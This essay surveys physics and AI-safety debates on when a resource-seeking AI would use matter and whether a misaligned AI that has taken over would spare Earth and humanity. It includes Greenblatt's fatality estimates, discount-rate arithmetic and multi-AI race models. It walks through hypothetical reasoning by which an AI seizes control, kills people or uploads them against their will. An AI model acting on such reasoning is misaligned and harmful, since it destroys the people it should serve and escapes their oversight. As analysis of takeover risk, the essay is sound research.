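The cooling of the universe is therefore a reason to hurry. A civilization already has a reason to seize fuel, which loses negentropy if left alone. Bennett and colleagues add that it would want inert matter already at the temperature of its surroundings. Such matter would be thermodynamically useless in a universe that stayed at one temperature, but in a cooling one it can store heat or trap radiation. Earth's rock would qualify, though that doesn't settle whether an AI would miss one planet's worth of it.

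The argument applies to any activity that uses up negentropy, not just computing. One example is moving matter around for a galaxy-sized work of art, where the unavoidable loss comes from friction instead of computing errors. An AI that didn't care about computing could have the same reason to seize matter early.

The first condition would also have visible effects, because a civilization following this strategy would enclose its stars or put them out. The untouched stars that astronomers see are therefore evidence against such a civilization, as they are against sleepers with linear values. Bennett and colleagues suggest, at least half in jest, that dark matter could be mass that someone has stored, because it hardly gains entropy as it moves. They add that such a civilization might leave a few stars burning as public art.

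### Cooling and speed

Bennett and colleagues also correct Sandberg and colleagues' claim that cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings inevitably wastes energy. In principle, a battery can drive a heat pump between two bodies at the same temperature, making one hot and the other cold. Letting the heat flow back through an engine then recharges the battery without wasting energy.

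An AI could therefore refrigerate its computers today and have fewer errors to correct, so reducing errors is no reason to wait for a colder universe. Refrigeration does not avoid the Landauer limit, however.

Bennett and colleagues also point to a source of entropy that the aestivation argument leaves out. Running a computation at a finite speed produces a kind of friction, and the entropy this adds per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. But if errors occur at a steady rate, a step that takes twice as long also collects twice as many errors. Total entropy is lowest at the speed where friction and error correction add equal amounts.

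When negentropy is scarcer than hardware, that speed may be very slow. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post about the comment, Hanson argues that this is a reason to start as soon as possible, since slow work takes more time. He adds that a civilization would have to stay fairly active anyway to detect and respond to attacks.

### What the model leaves out

Keeping heat for hundreds of billions of years is the hardest practical requirement, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that insulation has limits they didn't examine. The heat from the kilogram of hydrogen in the earlier example would warm a ball of rock 800 metres across by about one degree. Without insulation, the ball would radiate around 900 megawatts at 300 K. To keep even half its heat for the 340 billion years it takes the sky to reach 10^-8 K, it could lose no more than about 5 thousandths of a watt on average.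 Larger stores would do better because they have less surface for their volume, but they would still need extraordinarily good insulation.

If insulation that good is impossible, the case for early activity weakens, because entropy put into rock now would leak into the sky along with the heat. Saving unburned fuel would then be safer, since hydrogen can keep its fusion energy without insulation as long as it stays out of stars.

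Getting rid of heat is also slower in a colder universe. A commenter on *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a forum post, calculates that a Dyson sphere radiating the Sun's whole output at 4 K would need a radius of about 0.15 light-years. At 0.003 K, the radius would be some 270,000 light-years, several times that of the Milky Way's disc of stars. The civilization could use far less power, but then the engine might have to run for longer than the matter lasts. Bennett and colleagues note that heat exchange with the background slows as its photons thin out, but their formula assumes that the engine works much faster than the sky cools.

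The model also treats the background as an unlimited bath with a falling temperature. Real background radiation spreads out and loses pressure as it cools, and a limited region of space can hold only a limited number of kinds of light wave. The problem becomes severe near the horizon temperature, where the radiation would be brightest at a wavelength of about 110 billion light-years, more than six times the distance to the horizon. Bennett and colleagues say these limits might invalidate both Sandberg and colleagues' argument and their own reply to it.

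They list other gaps. The ordinary thermodynamics they use lets a system exchange arbitrarily small amounts of energy, but atoms have a finite size. Photons might also have a tiny mass. Experiments show only that it is below 10^-18 electronvolts, and that limit is 10^17 times the typical thermal energy at 10^-31 K. If photons have even a small fraction of the allowed mass, background radiation near the horizon temperature wouldn't behave like light.

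Bennett and colleagues say these gaps make it unclear whether waiting would be worthwhile, even for a civilization that had met both conditions. The largest gains are the least certain, because they depend on temperatures at which most of these problems are worst.

### Replies

Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized his argument fairly. He and his co-authors, Armstrong and Ćirković, also helped by email while Bennett's group was building the model, but they didn't endorse it. They don't appear to have published a reply, and no later physics paper seems to have tested the dispute in a realistic model of an expanding universe.

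In the same forum discussion, one commenter defends the aestivation argument by saying that the critique shows only that a civilization can get "the same advantage even without waiting", and that the surprising claim was that such a large advantage exists at all. The point about the size of the advantage is fair, since Bennett and colleagues' own formula gives an enormous number of erasures when the sky is very cold. But the claim that a civilization can get the same advantage without waiting goes too far, because what it can do early depends on how much entropy its matter and boxes can absorb.

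## One AI without rivals: is sparing Earth worth the delay?

Sandberg's group and Bennett's group disagree about when a patient AI would use its resources, but both expect it to gather them early, and it would start on Earth. An AI with no rivals could go slowly and leave the planet intact. AI safety researchers have argued at length about whether it would, mostly in blog posts and the comments under them.

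The argument is about what would happen after a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict badly with what its developers intended, took control of the world. The main participants all think such a takeover would be a disaster, but they disagree about whether people would survive it.

### Why an indifferent AI would use up Earth

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that doesn't care about people at all. It could burn living things for energy to think faster or finish its probes sooner, and so reach galaxies it would otherwise miss. From memory, he estimates that a square metre of biosphere contains about ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day.

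That fuel wouldn't matter for long. Everything alive on Earth holds roughly 2 × 10^22 joules, about 30 years of humanity's present energy use, but the Sun gives off as much in 50 microseconds. Soares replies that the AI can take both the biosphere and the Sun, and that an indifferent AI will take anything that yields more energy than collecting it uses.

He also thinks people would be a threat to the AI, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. Killing everyone seems easier to him than guarding against that indefinitely. He thinks people keep cows because we can't yet turn the same material into something we like better, so the example doesn't reassure him. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and those that remain are mostly here because some people enjoy having them.

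Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, disputes some optimists' claim that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI to give that up to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but would need a reason to give.

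The swarm would lose more sunlight than this by keeping Earth lit, because nearly all the light that escaped through a gap would miss Earth. The loss would be one part in 70,000 of the Sun's output, some 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, unless collectors further out caught the light that missed. Even without those collectors, the gap would lengthen the six-hour launch by only 0.3 seconds.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to people's own needs. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. An AI would provide this power only if it preferred that to every other use of it. Most people could likewise afford to keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar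 but don't. The supplement adds that the AI would start out on Earth, with oceans it could use for cooling and rock it could turn into probes. Leaving these alone would slow its expansion, and galaxies would be moving out of its reach in the meantime.

An AI could take people's sunlight instead of trading with them, and it would gain by doing so unless they could turn that sunlight into something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make from the same light. Economists have known for two centuries that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves the better country one hour of work in 26 and the worse one five hours in 50. But the example assumes that both countries keep their land and their workers.

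Several readers objected to the comparison with Arnault, who has given roughly a thousandth of his fortune to charity. One pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Neither objection refutes Yudkowsky's narrow claim that wealth doesn't give an AI a reason to spare anything. The AI would need some motive, and the remaining question is how strong that motive would have to be.

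### The price in time

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, complained that the argument had no numbers. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. An AI that developed as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect, and Christiano thinks that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by "more like a month than a year".

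His figures agree well with the physics. Galaxies are moving out of reach at a rate that means a month's delay loses about 1.5 × 10^-11 of the reachable universe, or one part in 66 billion. A delay of two days loses a trillionth, and a delay of five and a half years loses a billionth.

The material in Earth hardly matters by comparison. The stars that move out of reach in a month have almost 10^15 times Earth's mass, so the AI loses an Earth's mass of stars about every three nanoseconds. If taking Earth apart delayed its probes by even a second, the AI would lose far more than it gained.

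In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) distinguishes three things an AI might preserve. The AI would have to give up the most to preserve Earth itself, with its environment more or less intact. It would give up less by keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruins the planet around them. It would give up the least by keeping only uploads, which are people whose brains it has scanned and now runs as software.

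| What the AI keeps | Delay, by Greenblatt's guess | Share of resources, by Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's environment | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Probably under a billionth |
| People, in shelters | Probably under a month, very likely under a year | Probably well under a billionth |
| Uploads only | Not given | Perhaps a trillionth or less |

Nearly all of these losses come at the start. Greenblatt estimates that giving people a whole star to live around permanently would take far less than 10^-20 of the AI's resources. He imagines the AI expanding its industry at full speed until it can build shelters quickly, pausing if necessary to move everyone in, and then continuing.

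A month looks short for that. Moving eight billion people in 30 days means moving about 270 million a day, some 20 times as many as the world's airlines carry, and many people would hide or resist. An AI with far more industry than exists today might manage it. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were badly wrong, since a ten-year evacuation would still lose only about two parts in a billion.

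Saving Earth's environment would mean moving heavy industry into space earlier. One reader suggested that an AI would lose much more time by starting with the Moon and then Mercury than by using Earth for parts. Greenblatt's estimate of a delay of less than three years is plausible if the AI already has machines that can copy themselves from bare rock. Industry that doubles every year could grow for about six years before its waste heat noticeably warmed Earth, and by then it would have 65 times humanity's present power supply for launching those machines. If the machines took another 50 years to develop, waiting for them would reduce what the AI could eventually obtain by nine parts in a billion.

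### What patience changes

For an agent with a positive discount rate, a delay costs more than lost galaxies, because it also pushes everything the agent wants further into the future. If sparing Earth delays the AI's whole expansion by *D* years, the share of value it loses is approximately

*D* × (1.8 × 10^-10 + *r*)

where *r* is its yearly discount rate and the first number is the yearly loss of galaxies. The table gives the result for one month.

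| Discount rate per year | Share lost to a month's delay | One part in |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 × 10^-11 | 66 billion |
| One part in a billion | 9.8 × 10^-11 | 10 billion |
| 0.0012% | 10^-6 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 8.3 × 10^-5 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 8.3 × 10^-4 | 1,200 |

An AI that discounts at 1% a year loses about 55 million times as much from a month's delay as a perfectly patient one. The impatient AI has almost no interest in other galaxies because it couldn't reach them for millions of years. It would give up a month of whatever it planned to do over the next few centuries.

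An AI that plans to store its resources and compute in a colder era loses less from a delay than one that computes right away. Starting to compute a month later, hundreds of billions of years from now, makes no meaningful difference to it, so it loses only the galaxies it fails to acquire because of the delay.

Greenblatt calls an AI effectively impatient if it loses much more than one part in a million of the value it could gain by waiting a month. A discount rate of 0.0012% a year produces a loss of one part in a million per month. He adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over, since much of the value might be lost by the time it succeeded, and would be more willing to make deals with people.

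A more patient AI therefore needs less motive to spare Earth. An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year would spare Earth only if it were willing to give up nearly a thousandth of everything it values to keep people alive. For a perfectly patient AI, one part in 66 billion would be enough. Greenblatt treats a motive as large if the AI would give up more than a thousandth. He puts the chance of a large motive at perhaps 30% and the chance of one that is at least small at 85%.

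A patient AI would still need a reason to spare Earth. If it cared nothing for Earth, it wouldn't accept even a second's delay to spare it, however long it was willing to wait for other things.

A yearly risk of losing everything has the same effect in the formula as a discount rate, so an AI that believed it was unsafe would count the delay from sparing Earth as a larger loss, even if it had no rivals.

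### One person's odds

In what he calls "pretty low-effort notes", Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is a 25% chance of human extinction, and that on average about half of the people now alive would die. These figures don't account for how likely a takeover is.

The estimates also include deaths unrelated to what an AI would lose by waiting. An AI might kill people to seize power, or because its training left it with a hostile aim. For an AI that is already secure, the relevant part of the estimate is deaths from industrial expansion. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 15% and the average share of people killed at about 30%.

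To reach those figures, he starts with the 85% chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, which leaves about 70%. A small motive might fail because the AI is impatient, several AIs are competing, or the AI never gets round to acting on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take little effort but are unrelated to the rest of their work, and an AI might be too. The chance of a large motive improves the odds a little. He ends with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, which he later raised to about 35% in the comments.

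The answer depends almost entirely on the 85% estimate, which isn't based on any measurement. Part of it comes from the chance that the AI cares about people for their own sake, and part from the chance that someone else makes it worthwhile to keep them. Soares rejects the first part because he thinks making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it in many ways. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little, but not 10%.

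### A share of resources, or a price in galaxies

By Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies, one part in 66 billion is about a third of a galaxy, which is several billion stars even if the average galaxy is much smaller than the Milky Way. Two AIs that seem to care about Earth to the same slight degree could therefore make opposite choices if one considered the tiny fraction and the other considered the number of stars.

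A reader raised this under Greenblatt's post, using fruit as an example. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples, unless they get tired of peaches. In the same way, an AI with a slight liking for Earth would give it up whenever it preferred what it could do with the extra galaxies. The reader concluded that small motives aren't enough by default, and that the AI's mind would need some extra feature to make them count.

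Two simple formulas show the difference. Let *G* be the number of galaxies the AI reaches. For an AI with linear values that also likes Earth, the value of an outcome is

*V* = *G* + *v*

if Earth survives and just *G* if it doesn't, where *v* is Earth's worth measured in galaxies. The AI accepts a month's delay only if *v* is more than about a third. It might value Earth as highly as a million stars put to their best possible use and still destroy it, because the month would cost it billions of stars. It makes no difference that the AI has 20 billion other galaxies.

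For the other kind of AI, the value might be

*V* = ln *G* + *s*

again with the second term only if Earth survives. Losing a small fraction of *G* lowers ln *G* by that same fraction, so the AI accepts the month if *s* is more than 1.5 × 10^-11. This holds whether it can reach a thousand galaxies or a trillion.

Greenblatt replied that he means the second kind of caring, in which an agent will spend perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on something, however rich the agent becomes. He would call the first kind a slight preference. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep people, who were just the first to use the atoms. But he doesn't think very capable minds have to be like that. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

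Another reader called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect an advanced AI to care in shares. This reader argued that humans do so because they have trouble grasping large numbers, and that a superintelligence with the same weakness would be worse at many other things. A third reader pointed out that share-based caring could also fail if the AI wanted to give a small share to each of an enormous number of causes, including humanity. It might then run out before it had covered the resources lost to the delay.

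Christiano and Greenblatt's best evidence is human behaviour. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting gods they doubt exist and treating fictional characters well. This shows that a capable mind can devote a small share of its resources to a concern, but not that training will produce an AI that does. Also, no human has ever been able to gain a galaxy by giving up one of these concerns.

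Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that mixed motives would protect Earth. If training leaves an AI with a hundred unrelated desires, just one that more energy can always satisfy a little further gives the AI a reason to enclose the Sun. If the AI adds its desires together, as in the first formula, that single desire will determine nearly every choice about galaxies. If it instead divides its resources among its desires, even a minor desire's share could be enough to spare Earth. Nobody knows which description better fits an AI trained by current methods.

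An AI might also refuse on principle to kill the people already living on Earth. A commenter on Soares's post thinks AIs trained on human culture could pick up this kind of respect for others' boundaries. Such an AI would have no wish to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone, no matter how many stars it lost by delaying.

### What a small motive would buy

By Greenblatt's ranking, an AI would give up less by keeping only people alive than by also preserving the rest of Earth. An AI with a very small motive to keep humanity going would choose the option that required it to give up the least. It could boil the oceans with everyone in shelters, or scan people's brains and discard the rest. It would keep forests and seas only if it cared about them directly, or cared about people enough to leave them the world they want to live in.

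People would disagree about whether someone who was uploaded had survived or had died and been copied. Greenblatt counts scanning people against their will as killing them, unless they would accept it after thinking it over. One critic expects an AI to decide that it knows better than people do what they would want after a month's reflection. Greenblatt answers that keeping people physically alive takes so few more resources than uploading them that an AI acting for their sake would probably respect their wishes.

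Soares worries instead that an AI would care about something resembling humans, then build an improved version and dispose of the originals. He thinks this moderately likely. He suspects that people would do the same to nature, and that if they set out to preserve wild animals, they might redesign them so that they no longer suffered. A reader of Greenblatt's post lists aims an AI might have for Earth that sound kind but could be fatal, such as making it beautiful, filling it with intelligent life or curing cancer for good. If a tiny motive is enough to decide Earth's fate, that motive could be one of these.

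### A kind AI with the same arithmetic

An AI with the best intentions could reach the same result. Suppose it wants as many happy lives as possible and counts every life equally, whenever it is lived. By Bostrom's figures, each star could support 10^25 simulated minds. The billions of stars lost to a month's delay could support more than 10^34 minds at once, compared with eight billion people on Earth now. Even a two-day delay to scan everyone's brain would lose hundreds of millions of stars, so an AI that acted on this calculation wouldn't stop to scan anyone.

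An AI that sacrifices the present for a bigger future would not have to do so forever, because the reachable universe is finite. Once its probes have left, there is no larger future to sacrifice anything for, and the AI can start creating the lives it wanted.

Such an AI might be perfectly aligned with the goal its designers wrote down, but the goal itself would be wrong. Most people think it is wrong to kill someone even to allow many others to be born. On a person-affecting view, the trillions not yet born have no moral claim, so nearly all the moral weight belongs to the eight billion people alive now.

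Doubt about ethics could also stop a kind AI from killing everyone. Suppose it saw a one-in-a-billion chance that doing so would be a mistake that ruined everything that followed, perhaps because a mind capable of it would go on to make other terrible choices. The expected loss would be a billionth of the future's value, or 66 times the loss from a month's delay. The argument works even for linear values, because the possible loss grows with the number of galaxies the AI controls.

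### Trade, knowledge and unknown aliens

Other arguments for sparing Earth have the same structure. In the discussion of Soares's post, Carl Shulman mentions that people might be useful for science, and that an AI can't be sure how other powerful beings would respond to humanity's destruction. Any benefit that improved the AI's prospects everywhere by more than one part in 66 billion would justify a month's delay.

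Earth is the only planet known to have life, and the only one known to have produced a species that built an AI. Studying it could help an AI predict what aliens are like, which might matter in every galaxy it reaches. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future superintelligence, adds that preserving the biosphere may take fewer resources than destroying it and recreating it later. Both are reasons not to rush into anything irreversible. But Earth's value for study would no longer protect it once the AI had recorded what it wanted to know.

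Aliens might reward an AI for keeping humanity alive, or punish it for destroying humanity. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that aliens would distrust an AI that had betrayed its creators, as one billionaire would be wary of another known for turning on his benefactors. Another commenter replied that people would be like rocks to a superintelligence, unable to negotiate. If aliens saw people that way too, they might not count killing them as a betrayal. They would also find it hard to check from far away how the AI had treated anybody. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens, but it could do that without keeping the people alive.

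Greenblatt thinks trade is more likely than kindness to make AIs keep people alive. In a later comment, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would give them sufficient reason, if they cared about such trades and nobody offered them more for something else. A critic doubted that the chance was even 10%, since different buyers might want people frozen, copied or kept in a zoo.

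In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes a trade that humanity itself would offer a misaligned AI. If people build a well-behaved superintelligence, they could later run many realistic simulations of worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI has just taken over. They would give ten real planets to each AI that left its simulated humans alone. A misaligned AI in the real world couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation, so it would have a reason to leave humans alone too.

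If sparing Earth means giving up one planet, the AI gains on average when the chance that it is in such a simulation seems higher than 1 in 11. But most of what it would lose by sparing Earth comes from delay. An AI with linear values that thought it equally likely to be in the simulation or not would want at least a third of a galaxy to make up for a month's delay. If it put the chance of being in the simulation at 1 in 11, it would want about three galaxies. A civilization with billions of galaxies could provide either amount.

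A successful civilization would also have to want to make this trade. Matolcsi admits that a total utilitarian would consider it a bad deal, because the civilization gives up more planets than it saves elsewhere. He would make the trade anyway for the sake of friends and their children in worlds where things went wrong. He reports Soares's objection that humanity's chance of success may already be so small that the survivors wouldn't have enough resources to rescue everyone else. The scheme also depends on the AI committing to spare people before it is smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

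Tiny probabilities can also count against sparing Earth, because the people an AI spared might one day build a machine that could threaten it. Christiano thinks an advanced civilization could hold the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion for less than a trillionth of its resources, and Shulman adds that it would have enough resources for several superintelligent guards per person. But for an AI with linear values, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything still carries an expected loss 66 times that of a month's delay. To make the expected loss smaller than the delay's, the guards would have to bring that chance below one in 66 billion.

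## Several AIs racing: why a small delay becomes expensive

An AI without rivals that waits a month to protect Earth loses about one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe. An AI with a rival can lose far more in the same month, because the rival keeps growing. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano points out that developing a couple of days faster gives AIs as a whole almost nothing in the long run but can give one of them a much larger share. He thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

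Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how easily a single AI could get far enough ahead to end such a fight early. An AI that won quickly would have no rivals left, so it could safely wait. The danger to Earth is greatest if the AIs stay roughly equal through the years when industry grows fastest.

### The price of a month

Suppose two AIs each control half of all industry, and each half doubles every year. One of them stops growing for a month to protect Earth. By the end of the month, the other has grown by a factor of 2^(1/12), or 1.059. The cautious AI's share has fallen from 50% to 1/(1 + 1.059), which is 48.6%. Its share stays there after it resumes growing, because both AIs then grow at the same rate.

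If the pause lasts for a time *d* and industry doubles in a time *D*, the cautious AI's share becomes

1 / (1 + 2^(*d*/*D*))

The faster industry grows, the more a pause of a given length costs.

| Doubling time | Share after a two-day pause | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 49.95% | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| One year | 49.9% | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| One month | 48.9% | 33.3% | 0.02% |
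| Two weeks | 47.5% | 18.2% | 0.000001% |

The doubling time in the last row comes from *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008). Hanson thinks growth could become that fast within this century, based on how much it sped up after people took up farming and later industry.

If each AI's share of industry becomes its share of galaxies, and industry doubles every year, the cautious AI loses about 290 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies by pausing for a month. An AI without rivals would lose a third of one galaxy from the same pause. As a proportion of what each could have had, the cautious AI's loss is nearly 2 billion times as large. The rival gains almost all of the galaxies the cautious AI loses, so the two AIs together lose hardly anything.

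An AI that pauses loses a larger fraction of its share when it has more rivals. If ten equal AIs each double their industry every year, one that stops for a month loses about 5% of its share, compared with 2.9% when there are two. Lasting slower growth is worse than a single pause. If protecting Earth made an AI's industry double every 13 months instead of every 12, its share would fall from 50% to 37% in ten years.

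A pause by only one AI wouldn't save Earth either. If one of the two AIs permanently shut down all its industry, the other's waste heat would reach any given level only one doubling later than their combined waste heat would have. With yearly doublings, the shutdown would delay the harm to Earth by a year.

These figures assume that sunlight and matter belong to whoever reaches them first. If each AI had a secure claim to half the Sun's output and half the galaxies, the cautious one would occupy its share a month late and lose no more than it would without a rival.

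### When the stronger side takes everything

The cautious AI could do much worse than 48.6%. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and each want as much of the universe as possible. He finds that when each group can see the other's plans, the one with more resources can claim every target first.

In his model, a group has resources with a total mass *R*. It builds *N* probes of mass *m* and converts everything else into energy to launch them. Let γ be a moving probe's total energy divided by the energy in its mass at rest. Then

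γ = *R* / (*Nm*)

and the probe's speed, as a fraction of light speed, is √(1 − 1/γ²).

Suppose the AI that paused for a month can launch its probes with γ = 2, or 86.6% of light speed. Its rival has 5.9% more resources, so it can send identical probes to the same targets with γ = 2.12, or 88.2% of light speed. Over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space, the rival arrives 20 million years earlier. The rival also reaches every other target first, so the month's pause leaves the cautious AI with no share.

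The weaker side's best hope is to concentrate on some of the targets and keep its choice secret. If it puts all its resources into half of them, its γ doubles to 4, and its probes travel at 96.8% of light speed and reach all of those targets before the stronger side's probes. If the stronger side knew which half, it could concentrate its own resources there and still win, though it would have to give up other targets, at least at first. The weaker side could therefore keep a substantial share by hiding or randomizing its plans.

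A speed limit also helps the weaker side. If dust makes it too dangerous to travel faster than, say, 99% of light speed, using more energy no longer gets a probe there sooner. A month's head start matters little on a billion-year journey, because a rival could make it up by averaging one part in 12 billion faster. Sandberg expects groups at the speed limit to gamble by sending many probes that will probably fail. The richer side can send more of them, but it no longer takes everything.

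The result also requires that nobody can take resources that someone else has already claimed. Sandberg argues that an owner could destroy its resources instead of surrendering them, which would leave an invader worse off. That threat wouldn't deter an attacker who only wanted the owner gone. The assumption looks weakest inside the solar system, where two AIs' collectors would both orbit the Sun and one AI could block the other's sunlight by building closer in.

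Sandberg adds that rational groups might wait to launch until their technology had stopped improving. That wait might not be peaceful for Earth, because the side with more resources wins, so each AI would have a reason to spend the time building as much industry as it could.

### How much a race would burn

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks what happens when such a race goes on for many generations. Colonists send out "seeds". Each seed lands at an oasis, such as a star, grows an industry there and launches more seeds. An empty oasis goes to whoever lands first. The colonists start with varied values and pass them on to their descendants. After enough generations, everyone at the front descends from colonists who moved outwards at the highest speed they could sustain, whatever else they wanted.

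On average, only one of the seeds launched from each oasis at the front survives to settle another. If more than one survived, some colonists could launch sooner or fly farther, lose more seeds and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new front, so under competition any surplus of survivors is given up for speed.

Hanson's model predicts vast unused resources behind the front, because projects such as enclosing a star may take too long to benefit colonists in a hurry. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. He doesn't estimate what share of the universe the colonists would burn.

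*Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes probes that collect matter and copy themselves along the way without stopping, so that a whole fleet is ready to settle a galaxy on arrival. Suppose an ordinary probe sets out 10,000 years before such a fleet, at the same speed. By the time the fleet arrives, the ordinary probe's descendants can have settled a region at most 10,000 light-years in radius, which is a small part of a galaxy like ours, and the fleet can take the rest.

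Collecting matter at that speed is extremely wasteful because the matter is almost at rest, and a probe has to accelerate it by throwing some of it backwards. Even with a perfect engine whose exhaust is light, a probe moving at 99% of light speed can keep at most 7% of the mass it picks up. At 99.9%, the limit is 2%. The essay concludes that racing colonizers would burn as fuel a large proportion, perhaps most, of the resources they could reach.

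That seems too pessimistic. A reader of the essay objects that very fast probes save little time for the extra energy they use. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and shortens the journey by less than 1%. A passing probe would also have very little time to dismantle a star. Since the fastest practical launch needs only a small part of the resources within reach, Sandberg doesn't expect settlement alone to waste much. But he warns of major waste if settlers lose contact before anyone has set good ground rules.

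A race could waste almost nothing on the scale of the universe and still consume all of Earth. Economists have a simple model of such contests. Two rivals each own resources *x* and compete for a prize worth *V*, which they divide in proportion to what each burns in the attempt. An AI that burns *c* while its rival burns *b* ends up with

*x* − *c* + *V* × *c* / (*c* + *b*)

When two AIs each choose the best response to the other, each burns *V*/4, where *V* is the value of the prize. If each owns half a galaxy and the prize is one more galaxy, each burns a quarter of a galaxy to win the half it could have had by agreement. If each owns half the solar system and the prize is billions of galaxies, *V*/4 is far more than either has, so both burn everything they own.

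The model assumes that an AI always wins more by burning more. The six-hour launch suggests otherwise, since a small part of the solar system could be enough to send fast probes to every reachable galaxy. If both AIs can do that easily, neither gains much by burning Earth too.

### What competition selects for

Sandberg and colleagues expect the largest projects to select for patience. Hanson's model also predicts selection for patience, but of a peculiar kind. Colonists at the front value a new colony only by how far ahead of or behind the front it is, whatever the date. They would wait any length of time for an investment whose returns kept up with the front. But a colony that stays where it is falls further behind every year and becomes less valuable to them.

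Earth would be the first oasis the colonists left behind. In the later essay, Hanson expects colonies at the front to grow as fast as possible, without regard for what happens to an oasis after its seeds have left. Under the earlier model, colonists shouldn't leave the solar system in earnest until growth here begins to slow, so they would use up the best opportunities for fast growth near home before they launched.

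Hanson's conclusions depend on how far a probe can travel in one trip, because selection needs many generations. He assumes that no probe can reliably cross a million light-years without stopping. If probes can fly directly from the solar system to distant galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, there are very few generations, so selection has little chance to change what the colonists want. Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

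Selection would also be limited while industry grows within the solar system. Going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings. If an AI's growth rate were 1% lower than that of an otherwise equal rival, because it took some care of its surroundings, it would still have 42% of the total at the end. If its growth rate were 10% lower, it would have less than 5%. A slight concern for people could survive the race if it slowed growth only slightly, but AIs that designed their own successors might drop it for even that small advantage.

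A patient AI could avoid the handicap altogether, whatever its values, by copying the fastest way of gathering resources and acting on those values only once nobody can take the resources away. Knowing that selection favors speed would then help us little in predicting how the universe will look in the end.

A civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy lives might race against one that wants only to spread. The first civilization's probes would need instructions to start creating those lives once the race is over. The probes already carry an enormous amount of data for navigation and industry, so the extra instructions would weigh almost nothing. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years, which is far less than the ordinary variation between journeys.

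The reachable universe is finite, so the race ends before this tiny handicap matters. In an endless universe, the handicap would eventually be decisive. The instructions could also stay intact on the journey, because computers can compare spare copies and correct errors, which keeps mutations much rarer than in living things. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, the civilization would have less and less reason to use resources for speed, and could start putting them toward the lives it wanted.

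This is good for the distant galaxies, but it doesn't help Earth. An AI can wait until the race is over to create happy lives, but existing people and forests need protection from the start, because the race begins with the industry around them. A patient AI that cared about Earth might restore the biosphere later from records, but it couldn't bring back the people who had died. Patience makes it easier for an AI to give up Earth in the race, since it is willing to wait as long as necessary for everything else it wants.

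### Agreements that include Earth

A reader of *Relativistic Colonization* suggests that it would be better for a singleton to form before anyone develops powerful space technology. The essay focuses instead on what kind of coordination would prevent the waste. In Earth's case, the rivals would need a common rule that slowed them all down equally, but they wouldn't need to merge or agree about everything.

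If both AIs in the earlier example pause for a month, each still has 50%, and each loses only one part in 66 billion to the expansion of space. But either one could break the pause and take 51.4%, which is 2.9% more than its original share. Without enforcement, the pause holds only if each AI values Earth at more than 2.9% of everything it expects to own. With a binding agreement, that threshold falls to one part in 66 billion, nearly 2 billion times lower.

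Only one of the AIs has to care about Earth. Suppose the other is indifferent but would accept the rule if it lost nothing by it. The first AI could compensate it for the delay and would then lose about one part in 33 billion of its own resources in total. The indifferent AI might hold out for more, since the first would rather give up extra resources than lose Earth. It might also threaten Earth to get better terms on something else. If neither AI cares, they would divide the planet between them under an agreement not to waste resources.

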